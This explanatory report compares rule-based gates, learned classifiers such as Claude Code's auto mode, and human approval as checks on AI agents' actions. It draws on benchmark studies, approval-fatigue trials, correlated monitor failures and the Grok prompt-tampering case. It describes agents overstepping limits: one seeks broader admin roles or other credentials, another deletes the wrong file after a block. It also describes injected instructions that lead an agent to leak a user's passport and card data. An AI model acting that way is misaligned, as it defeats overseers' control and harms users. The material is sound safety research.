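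The researchers then added four gates. One blocks cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, one checks changes to baggage, one blocks any change to the number of passengers, and one blocks changes to a record the agent hasn't read. Success rose to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). With 15 fresh runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. When success required the agent to complete a task five times out of five, the rate rose from 8% without the gates to 26% with them.

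Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose by 19.2 points. In the other 24 tasks it rose by 5.0 points, which could easily be chance. Weighting each change by its share of the tasks gives

(26/50) × 19.2 + (24/50) × 5.0 ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points

The gates differed greatly in precision, the share of their blocks that were correct. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change. By that measure, all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks (5%) were.

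Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the 12-point gain, because it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. However, removing it from a set of five gates lowered the rate by only two points, which is surprisingly little if it produced nearly all the gain. The evidence for the gate's precision is stronger, although many of the 161 blocks must have come from repeated runs of the same few tasks.

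With the same gates, the score of a newer model, GPT-5.2, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment. They wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on a single set of tasks. They did not check whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Each rejection told the agent which rule it had broken, so some of the gain may come from that explanation.

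### Where gates add little

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates in two settings where they expected little benefit. The tools in τ²-bench's online shop already reject many forbidden requests, so a gate mostly repeats their checks. With gates, the success rate on eight shop tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be due to chance, but a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected requests. On BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool use, a gate that checked whether the requested tool existed blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

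The choice of tasks also affects the results. On eight airline tasks chosen for their many forbidden actions, the same gates raised success by 30 points instead of 12.4.

Three other research groups have tested rule-based gates on the same benchmark. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model translate the written policy into rules in advance. Ordinary code then repaired or discarded faulty rules, and the finished gate used no language model. Their agents ran on Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.3 70B.

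Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE, which has richer rules. It records which events could have influenced others. A rule can therefore block an email to an outsider if its contents may depend, even through several intermediate steps, on both a secret file and an untrusted document. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

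| Study | Agent model | Airline success, without and with gates | Shop success, without and with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 29.6%, 42.0% | Full set not tested |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2%, 71.6% | Full set not tested |
| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models | 68.8%, 71.2% | 73.9%, 66.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2%, 47.6% | 52.4%, 50.2% |
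| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8%, 46.8% | Not tested |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude, GPT and Gemini | 74.7%, 81.5% | 86.3%, 87.4% |

The studies used different simulated customers and settings, so only the two figures within a cell can be compared. Gates raised average success at the airline in every row, though some of the gains could be due to chance. At the shop, gates made little difference to success or lowered it. One of Sankar and colleagues' shop rules was stricter than the shop's own policy, which may explain part of the drop there.

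The FORGE tests used different rules and a different simulated customer, but they partly make up for the missing replication with GPT-5.2. That model's success rate on the airline tasks rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini's fell slightly, from 82.5% to 81.0%. FORGE blocked something in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and success in those 33 rose by 31.1 points. Spread over all 150, that is about 6.8 points (33/150 × 31.1), which accounts for the whole average gain.

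### What zero forbidden calls means

Without a gate, the five Qwen models made at least 33 calls that changed data against the rules, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, and with the gate they made none. The zero was guaranteed, as Sankar and colleagues acknowledge, because the same rules determine which calls may run and which count as forbidden. If the rules leave out a requirement, a call that breaks it will run and won't be counted.

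Yu and colleagues avoided this circularity by counting violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules. With gating, the share of Gemma's data-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% at the shop. The shop's gated figure was originally 3.3%, but an audit found that the hand-written rules had missed violations of two requirements, one of which limits where refunds may go. Adding rules for them roughly doubled the measured rate, although the agent's behaviour had not changed.

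The definition of a violation matters just as much. Yu and colleagues found 234 violations in 250 ungated airline conversations, far more than the 33 that Sankar and colleagues found in 1,390. The two studies used different models and also treated consent differently. The airline gate mostly blocked changes that the customer had not confirmed, and Sankar and colleagues could not check for consent when they replayed the ungated conversations. Yu and colleagues also required a separate confirmation for each change, even though a customer who agreed to two changes at once would hardly be harmed by the second. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, their ungated rate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%.

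A gate can also reduce violations by stopping the agent from doing much. Llama's data-changing calls at the airline fell from 413 to 28, yet it succeeded in 117 of 250 conversations, about twice as many as before. So in at least 89 of those successes, the right outcome was to change nothing. A gate that blocked every change would have done equally well on those tasks, but it would be useless in a company where most requests are legitimate.

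Success rates can mislead in the other direction, because a run can break a rule and still end with the right database. This happened in 52 of Gemma's 239 successful shop runs without the gate and 11 of 229 with it. With the gate, the share of all runs that succeeded without breaking a rule rose from 41.0% to 47.8%, even though the overall success rate fell slightly. But this gain almost disappears if one confirmation can cover several changes.

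An AI agent can cause harm without making a call that changes data. Sankar and colleagues also tested their gate on DTap, a benchmark in which attackers try to manipulate the agent. The gate allowed no data changes in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis.

### Counting false blocks

In the tests against attackers, the strictest rules stopped most attacks but also much of the ordinary work. On DTap, Sankar and colleagues mostly limited the agent to reading data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Yu and colleagues found a similar result with simulated tasks on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Their rules stopped every attack, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%.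 The rules allowed the agent to act only on people, channels and links that the user had named, and many ordinary tasks require it to find these in messages.

Agents may complete more tasks when a rule-based check explains why it blocked a call. Average task success across the τ²-bench domains was 72.7% without LEANGUARD and 68.9% when agents were told only that a blocked call had not run. When the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly lower than 72.7%. The improvement from adding feedback could be due to chance, but agents also repeated blocked calls less often, and the share of blocked actions that they later completed properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

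A false block can also cause harm directly. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1 instead. The gate allowed this because the user's request contained a numbered list, and it treated the "1" in the list as a file name.

False blocks are easy to miss if the people who check a gate misunderstand the policy in the same way as its designers. Yu and colleagues' airline gate refused some cabin upgrades that the policy allows. Their hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the gate's rules with them could not reveal it. The researchers found the mistake only when they had another language model review the refusals against the full policy and then checked the disputed cases. Knight and Leveson found the same problem in separately written programs.

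Yu and colleagues also tested a draft rule for a telephone company by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. But a replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so it wouldn't have predicted the deletion of file 1.

Precision on a benchmark is also a poor guide to precision at work, where harmful commands are much rarer. Suppose a gate stops 95% of harmful commands and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If half the commands in a test are harmful, about 99% of its blocks will be correct. If the engineer's agent issues ten harmful and 20,000 harmless commands a year, the same gate will make about 9.5 correct blocks and 200 false ones, so fewer than 5% will be correct. A useful test therefore has to include a realistic proportion of harmless commands.

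### Who is at fault in these tests

In τ²-bench, the company is the operator, and the benchmark treats the company's written policy as correct. The agent is at fault if it breaks the policy. Palumbo and colleagues treat agents and outside content as possibly hostile, but they explicitly make a similar assumption, that the policy faithfully expresses what its owner wants. They also exclude policies that let anyone change them through the system. These choices are reasonable for a study of untrustworthy agents, but they leave out operators who write bad rules or loosen good ones.

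Some rules rely on the operator to define what is safe. In Yu and colleagues' simulated bank, the gate allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before. It refused every attempted payment to an attacker's account, but it would let through a payment to the wrong account if the user had typed the wrong number. In a travel test, an attacker's hidden instructions led the Llama agent to email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had supplied for another purpose. The gate allowed the email because the user had named the address.

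One of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks comes closest to testing human error. In it, a customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled all 16 runs correctly with the gates, but at most one of 16 in any setup without them. The gate checked the airline's own records, so the false statement made no difference. But the customer was lying and had no authority over the airline's rules, whereas an engineer who names the wrong database by mistake has authority to delete data.

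In a FORGE demonstration, a coding agent can't publish its changes until security scans have covered every recent edit. The rule would work the same way if an impatient engineer had told the agent to skip the scans. But a demonstration doesn't measure how often people give such orders or how much harm the rule prevents.

The closest work on loosened rules is Kahani and Bagherzadeh's mutation testing, which measured whether ordinary tests detected a missing restriction but did not measure the resulting damage.

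*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to represent authority when scoring the advice that AI systems give to operators of chemical plants. Each system has a set level of authority, which can shrink when sensor data becomes unreliable, but a claim from the model that a bigger step is needed can't increase it. In one case, the only acceptable answer is to refer the decision to someone else, even if the model has diagnosed the fault correctly. However, the framework scores the AI's advice, not the order a person gives.

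None of these studies deliberately introduces an operator's mistake and measures the harm with and without a gate.

### How to test a gate against operators' mistakes

Such a test could use a copy of a small software company, with a test database, a production database, backups and a coding agent. Before each run, the testers would write down what the engineer really wants, then introduce a fault in the engineer's order, the permissions or the rules. Each fault would need a harmless counterpart that looks as similar as possible, because otherwise a gate that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

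| Operator's fault | What the testers set up | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken order | The engineer means the test database but tells the agent to clear production | The company has archived the same production data and wants it cleared |
| Over-broad permission | A project file contains a token that can delete any storage volume | The engineer asks the agent to use the token to delete an empty volume |
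| Loosened rule | Someone has raised the limit of 100 deletions a day to 10,000 and forgotten to lower it | A planned clean-up needs the higher limit |

The testers would run every case without a gate, with a gate the engineer can't change, and with one the engineer can switch off. They would score the results against what they had written down, not the gate's rules. The main measures would be how many records were wrongly lost and how much legitimate work the gate stopped or delayed. If the gate asks for a further check, the score should include how long the check takes and whether it catches the mistake.

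A fixed rule-based check gives the same answer each time it sees the same order, so repeating one mistaken order a hundred times would reveal little about its coverage. Testers would need many different mistakes, ideally chosen from real incidents by people who haven't seen the rules. If the check stops all of n independently chosen mistakes, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would therefore take about 300 different mistakes and no misses.

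A language model could play the engineer in this part of the test, as it plays the customer in τ²-bench, but it would be a poor substitute for a person when measuring bypass because it doesn't get tired or eager to finish work. To measure that, the researchers would need real engineers with a backlog of tasks, a deadline and two databases with similar names. They could randomly vary the time pressure and the number of false blocks, then record who turned the gate off and which mistakes happened while it was off. This would give a direct estimate of the bypass rate b. Comparing these engineers with a group that had no gate would also show whether having one makes engineers check their orders less carefully.

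The participants would know that no real customer could lose data, so they might be more careless than they are at work. They might also be more careful, because they would know someone was watching.

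## Do fixed rules work better than human approval or learned classifiers?

The answer depends mainly on whether the user or the agent made the mistake. People who approve one command after another catch few of the dangerous ones. The best-studied learned classifier catches most dangerous commands that the agent came up with itself, but tends to allow whatever the user asked for. A fixed rule applies equally to commands from either source, but only if it covers them. Nobody seems to have tested all three methods on the same commands, so this section combines studies that each cover only part of the comparison.

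### One dangerous command in a long session

In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study, where they approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

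The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the learned classifier that now replaces most of Claude Code's prompts, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Adding human approval to the classifier would have helped very little. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers caught 5% of the commands that the classifier missed and 15% of those it caught. As with the separately written programs, some cases seem to have been harder for both.

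The trial has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. The classifier compares commands with the user's request, and no tester had asked for the planted command, which presumably made it easier to catch. A monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the trial.

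No group used fixed rules alone, so the trial can't show whether rules would have done better than the classifier. It does show that human approval is a weak alternative to both. The block rate of fixed rules would not fall after 50 prompts either, but it might be 95% or 30% depending on what the rules cover. Anthropic could test this with little effort by running a set of rules on the planted commands and on harmless ones from the same sessions.

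### Real sessions and real misses

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

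Users chose their own mode, so those who did riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm will be lower even if auto mode is no safer. The comparison also leaves out harm that the user explicitly requested, such as when an engineer tells the agent to clear the wrong database.

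An earlier test, in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, used 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something its user hadn't authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, it would wrongly block 80 of the 20,000 harmless commands the engineer's agent runs each year.

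Blocking fewer ordinary actions means missing more dangerous ones. Auto mode starts with a fast filter, which missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions but flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower step then reasons about each flagged action. This step removed nearly all the false blocks but also let through some dangerous actions the filter had caught.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them, which researchers call approval fatigue. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial may reflect this fatigue, though the testers may also have learned that the prompts were nearly always harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity, another AI company, also considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

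*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model, rather than a study of people, to argue that asking a person for approval more often can make a system less safe. The rates in Anthropic's trial show how this could happen. Suppose an agent issues ten harmful commands a year. If the engineer has to review all ten, along with so many harmless commands that they catch only 5% of the harmful ones, they will stop 0.5 on average. If they review only four of the ten, but few enough commands overall that they catch 17% of the harmful ones they see, they will stop 0.68, though in both cases more than nine of the ten would still run.

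Approval prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that the way users review actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script contains.

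People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the participants had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. Unlike in a long coding session, the prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third of them deserved a refusal. The actions were also much milder than the commands in Anthropic's trial, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

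In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It caught all seven unrequested actions and sent them to the person for approval, but people approved 46% of them.

A third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the first group after adjustment. But 114 of its 140 rules were "ask", and participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 that the task required. This is evidence that people are reluctant to write firm rules, not that firm rules fail. Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, though results were similar among the earlier, randomised participants. Nobody in the study could lose real money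 or data.

Yan suggests that a system could learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than preference. If people approve 95% of dangerous commands late in a session, the warning seems right, and a rule based on those approvals could make their mistakes permanent.

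### A classifier that takes the user's word

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who told the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

An engineer who names the wrong database consents much more clearly than that. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode and four other defences on tool calls that a task did not need. The researchers got the agent to propose these calls by putting an instruction in its system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. This was a side check on their method, using simulated banking, travel and office tasks, but it is the closest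 independent evidence on mistaken orders, and it is consistent with Anthropic's description of the design.

Anthropic chose this deference. It also tried a version of the classifier that saw only the agent's tool calls, not the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. A fixed rule that ignores intent has the same drawback.

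The few actions that auto mode refuses even on request could include some mistaken orders, and an organisation can add to that list.

Unclear instructions are also a problem for learned classifiers. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an external test in which auto mode's miss rate reached 81%. This was probably a stress test by Ji and colleagues, which Yan says used deliberately ambiguous prompts, so the figure is closer to a worst case than an average. In the same test, 36.8% of the actions were outside the classifier's scope. This may be largely because auto mode lets an agent edit files in the project folder without consulting the classifier.

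### What rules and classifiers each do better

A fixed rule makes no exceptions, however a request is worded, and engineers can read the rule and replay old commands through it to find out exactly what a change would do. With a classifier, they can only measure the effect of a change. Anthropic strengthened auto mode after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with simulated attacks. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

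A classifier may label the same thing differently each time, and a fixed rule that relies on its labels can be no more reliable than they are. Yan had a model label what various software tools could do, so that users' rules would apply to the right ones. The model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, and for five of them the label for the type of action differed between runs. In a simulation, "never" rules based on such labels failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

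The main advantage of classifiers is that they can take context into account. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked this because the role did not match the request. A fixed rule forbidding the role would also block people who needed it. Anthropic also designed auto mode to block an agent that hits a login error and starts searching for other credentials, which is roughly how the PocketOS agent found its token.

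Simple rules also leave out much of what developers care about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that Claude Code's built-in permission rules could enforce 16.6% of the security instructions developers write for it, and considers even that figure too high. A permission rule can match a file's name, but it can't check whether the file contains a secret. A purpose-built gate could enforce more because it can look things up in a database.

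The facts available to each check matter as much as how it decides. Anthropic withholds tool call results from the classifier so that text planted in them can't mislead it, but the classifier then can't learn from those results whether a database is live. The gate in the running example queries the database server to find out. Anthropic has since started supplying auto mode with some such facts, including whether a code upload's destination is public.

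*Think Before You Act* (2026) compares a learned judge with code checks on the simulated airline in τ²-bench. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 50% of tasks with neither check, 57.1% with the learned judge, 68% with code checks and 72% with both. The code checks contributed most of the gain, which makes sense because an airline's records contain most of the facts that its policy depends on. *AgentTrust* (2026) similarly reports that its learned judge alone does not beat rules on familiar cases.

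The study ran each of its 50 tasks only once, so the four-point gap between code checks alone and both together amounts to two tasks. It also measures success rather than harm. Its gate can send an action back twice but then lets the next attempt through unchecked, so it could not reliably prevent a deletion. The code checks ran as fixed rules, but a language model wrote them in advance.

### When AI monitors fail together

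Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested whether adding more classifiers can make up for the weaknesses of one, using a simulated agent that pays invoices. Each of the twelve monitors used one of four small language models to compare a proposed payment with one source of information: the invoice email, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website.

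When a source was false, the monitors that read it tended to approve the fraud together, whichever model they ran on. Sharing a source was a good predictor of failing together (rank correlation 0.70), but sharing a model family was not (0.01). So if classifiers from three companies all read the same invoice, they provide much less protection than three independent checks would.

Zanolini therefore recommends counting sources instead of votes. One such rule approved a payment when monitors with at least two different sources agreed to it. It blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best voting rule, and both rules let through 0.1% of fraudulent payments.

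Misleading text could also make the models reject correct payments. In one test, it caused ten of the twelve to do so, and the two that still approved had both read the invoice. No method of combining the twelve models' decisions could then protect against a forged invoice without also blocking these correct payments. Zanolini solved this by adding a rule engine, a fixed program that compares the payment with the company's record of the supplier. Misleading text can't change the result of that comparison, so there was always a second source of evidence. In an ordinary vote, the twelve models could have outvoted the rule engine.

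The benefit may be smaller with stronger models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored nearly all of the misleading text written for the small models. The rule engine also depends on accurate records, and it can't detect when a payment that matches every record is a duplicate. Zanolini concedes that rule engines alone would be enough if every source were a structured record, but a person or a model has to read an email or a contract clause.

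The study assumes that the request to pay is legitimate and excludes insiders. Checking against the supplier's record would catch a clerk's mistyped account number, but not a request to pay a bill that the company did not owe. At the engineer's company, two classifiers that read the same conversation would both take the wrong database name from it. A gate that checks the other team's retirement list uses a source that the engineer's mistake hasn't affected.

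### Which check should come first

Designs that combine rules and models usually apply the fixed prohibitions first. In an example from *HASTE* (2026), a gate rejects any action on a list of prohibitions, allows read-only and routine actions, and sends the rest to a language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) states the principle that a model's approval never overrides a mechanical rejection. Otherwise, anyone who could persuade the model could get past the rule.

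Rules that allow actions need more care than rules that forbid them, because an allowed action skips the model's review. Auto mode therefore suspends the broadest allow rules.

Auto mode uses human approval as a last resort, returning to it after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. People therefore see fewer prompts, and the repeated blocks give them a reason to be suspicious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

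The table shows how each check bears on four operator-driven failures, assuming that nobody has switched it off.

| Failure | Fixed rule | Learned classifier that considers consent | Approval by the same operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken order | Stops it if a rule covers the command | Usually treats the order as consent | Asks the person who made the mistake |
| Over-broad permission | Stops only the actions its rules describe | Can detect access that the task doesn't need | Helps if the prompt makes the access clear |
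| Lapse of supervision | Works as usual | Works as usual | Mostly fails |
| Deliberate misuse | Stops only the actions its rules describe | May detect a disguised version, but may also accept the user's authority | Fails |

A rough calculation suggests that a fixed gate and a classifier might stop more harmful commands together than either would alone. Suppose that of the agent's ten harmful commands a year, the agent initiates six and the engineer orders four by mistake. A fixed gate that covers 60% of each kind lets four through. A classifier that misses 17% of the commands the agent initiates and every mistaken order lets five through. If their misses are unrelated, the two together let through about two, of which 1.6 are mistaken orders. Those 1.6 would remain even if the classifier caught every command the agent initiated. Extending the rules to cover 80% of mistaken orders would halve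 them.

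## Who should control the monitor's rules and its off switch?

A gate that the engineer can edit still protects against the agent, and against the engineer's slips while the gate is on. To protect against more than that, someone else has to control the settings. This could be the engineer's employer, the supplier of the agent or the database, or an outside body such as a regulator. Each of them can also make mistakes, so giving one of them control prevents some operator-caused failures but not others.

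| Who holds the settings | Operator-driven failures that remain |
|---|---|
| The user | Bypass, loosened rules and deliberate misuse |
| The user's employer | Bad rules that the company chooses, exceptions under pressure from managers, misuse by administrators |
| The supplier | Customers' mistakes that a general rule doesn't cover, and the supplier's own errors, which can reach every customer |
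| An outside body | Mistakes too specific for a general rule, and anything that goes wrong between inspections |

Under all four arrangements, a working gate catches the mistaken orders its rules cover, even when nobody is watching.

Employer control of the monitor helps only if the people who can change its settings are under different deadlines from the engineer operating the AI system. If the manager who wants a migration finished by morning also approves exceptions to the monitor's rules, the engineer will probably get one. A company of three people may have nobody else who can review the request. An outside body can't review requests within seconds, so it can only set minimum rules and check that somebody enforces them.

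The engineer should be able to stop the agent under every arrangement. This is the opposite of switching off the gate, although people might call either one an off switch. The engineer could also be allowed to tighten the rules alone but need someone else's agreement to loosen them, because a rule that is too tight usually causes a delay, while one that is too loose can lead to the loss of the database.

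### A broker's limits on its customers' orders

US stock exchanges take orders from their members, who are mostly brokers. A hedge fund that wants to trade quickly can send its own orders under a broker's identifier. Before 2011, some of these orders reached the exchange without passing through any filter, a practice traders called "naked" access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, was concerned that some brokers relied on their customers to have controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

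The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), requires a broker to have controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over them and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

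In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff say that only the broker may change a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker may use another company's software, but that company must be independent of the customer, and a close business relationship can disqualify it even if the two have different owners. The controls may run on a computer at the customer's office, but the broker must then keep checking that nobody has tampered with them. The staff also reject "chase and cancel" systems, which let a bad order through and immediately try to cancel it.

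When a customer hits a limit, the broker may raise it if the circumstances justify doing so, and must record why. The broker earns money from the customer's trades, so it has a reason to raise the limit, but it is also legally responsible for every order placed under its identifier.

In the running example, the cloud provider would be in the broker's position and the engineer's company would be the customer. The provider could set a cap on deletions that only it could raise. A broker can base its limits on the customer's finances and trading patterns, but a cloud provider has no comparable measure of what a database is worth. Cloud contracts also usually limit the provider's liability for lost data, so it has less reason to refuse a risky request.

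The rule offers less protection when the broker makes the mistake. In August 2012, the broker Knight Capital installed new trading software on seven of its servers but missed the eighth. Old code on that server sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had no automatic control to stop orders once the firm exceeded its own capital limit. As with the Citigroup trade, the firm that made the mistake was also responsible for the limits.

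FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists continuing failures. Some firms raise a limit for the day without making sure it is lowered again afterwards. Others exempt certain types of order from the checks. FINRA recommends that firms approve and document each temporary increase, test that hard blocks work, and have a supervisor review the reasons staff give for releasing orders caught by a soft block. FINRA doesn't say how common the failures are, and nobody seems to have measured how many bad orders the rule has stopped. The rule is therefore better evidence that an industry can work this way than that doing so reduces harm.

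### Bypasses in a chemical plant

A chemical plant can't leave every decision about its shutdown system to a supplier, because its own staff have to maintain the system and start the plant. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems, generally calls for the shutdown system to be separate from the ordinary controls. It lets the company control bypasses but regulates how people use them.

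Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, describes two legitimate reasons for a bypass. One is maintenance, since testing a pressure sensor might otherwise shut down the plant. The other is a change in how the plant is running, especially at start-up. For example, a rule that stops a pump whenever the flow is low would keep the pump from ever starting, because the flow begins at zero.

The standard, as quoted by Instrumentation Tools, requires a log of every bypass and states that "All bypasses need authorization and indication." Indication means a light or message that shows the control room the protection is off. The company must also analyse the hazard beforehand and decide what will replace the missing protection, such as a worker watching the pressure gauge. The safety consultant Marszal says in *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast* that every bypass also needs a time limit.

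Regular testing deals with failures that nobody notices. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that some dangerous faults escape the system's own diagnostics. A shutdown valve that has rusted open, for instance, seems fine until it has to close. If such faults occur λ times a year and staff test every T years, a fault stays hidden for T/2 years on average. If the company also bypasses the system for a share u of the time, the chance that the protection is missing at a random moment is roughly

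λT/2 + u

If the monitor develops one fault every 50 years and is tested yearly, the first term is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. Bypassing it for 88 hours a year, less than four days, adds another 1% and doubles the risk. The increase will be larger if the bypasses happen during start-up and start-up is more dangerous than normal running.

For a software gate, the hidden fault is more likely to be an edit that disables a rule by accident. If that happens once a year, the rule would be off for about 4% of the year with monthly tests and about 1% with weekly tests. The company could set up a decoy database, mark it as production, and have a program try to delete it every night. If the deletion succeeds, the program alerts someone outside the engineer's team.

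The decoy test doesn't reveal missing rules. ProcessOnline's *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* warns that many companies wrongly relied on regular tests alone, although later changes to a plant can affect whether its safety systems still provide enough protection. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* therefore also asks companies to manage changes and control access to the software.

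Company managers can approve a bad bypass of a safety system even if they have to log it. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984, managers had shut down the refrigeration for a tank of toxic liquid, and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was awaiting repair. Gas leaked from the tank and killed thousands of people. A bypass log would have recorded who approved leaving each system out of service and when, but it would not have forced anyone to restore either one.

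### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one got around it.

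Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and promised extra checks on employees' changes to the prompt. The company also began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could review them.

xAI is the only source for this account, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Either employees could easily avoid the review, or the explanation leaves something out.

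A company needs to control who can change an AI system's prompt, just as it needs to control who can change a monitor's rules. xAI's review apparently depended on employees submitting their changes to it. An interlock would make Grok's servers reject any new prompt without a recorded approval from a second person. Amazon's mandatory peer review for production access, added after the Kiro outage, could work the same way if software enforces it. Publishing the prompts is a weaker safeguard. It helps outsiders notice a change afterwards, if the published prompt is the one in use.

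Even an enforced review offers limited protection when the same company supplies and operates the system. The second approver is an employee, who would have to refuse the company's owner to block a change the owner wants, so protection against such changes has to come from outside the company.

### What European law requires

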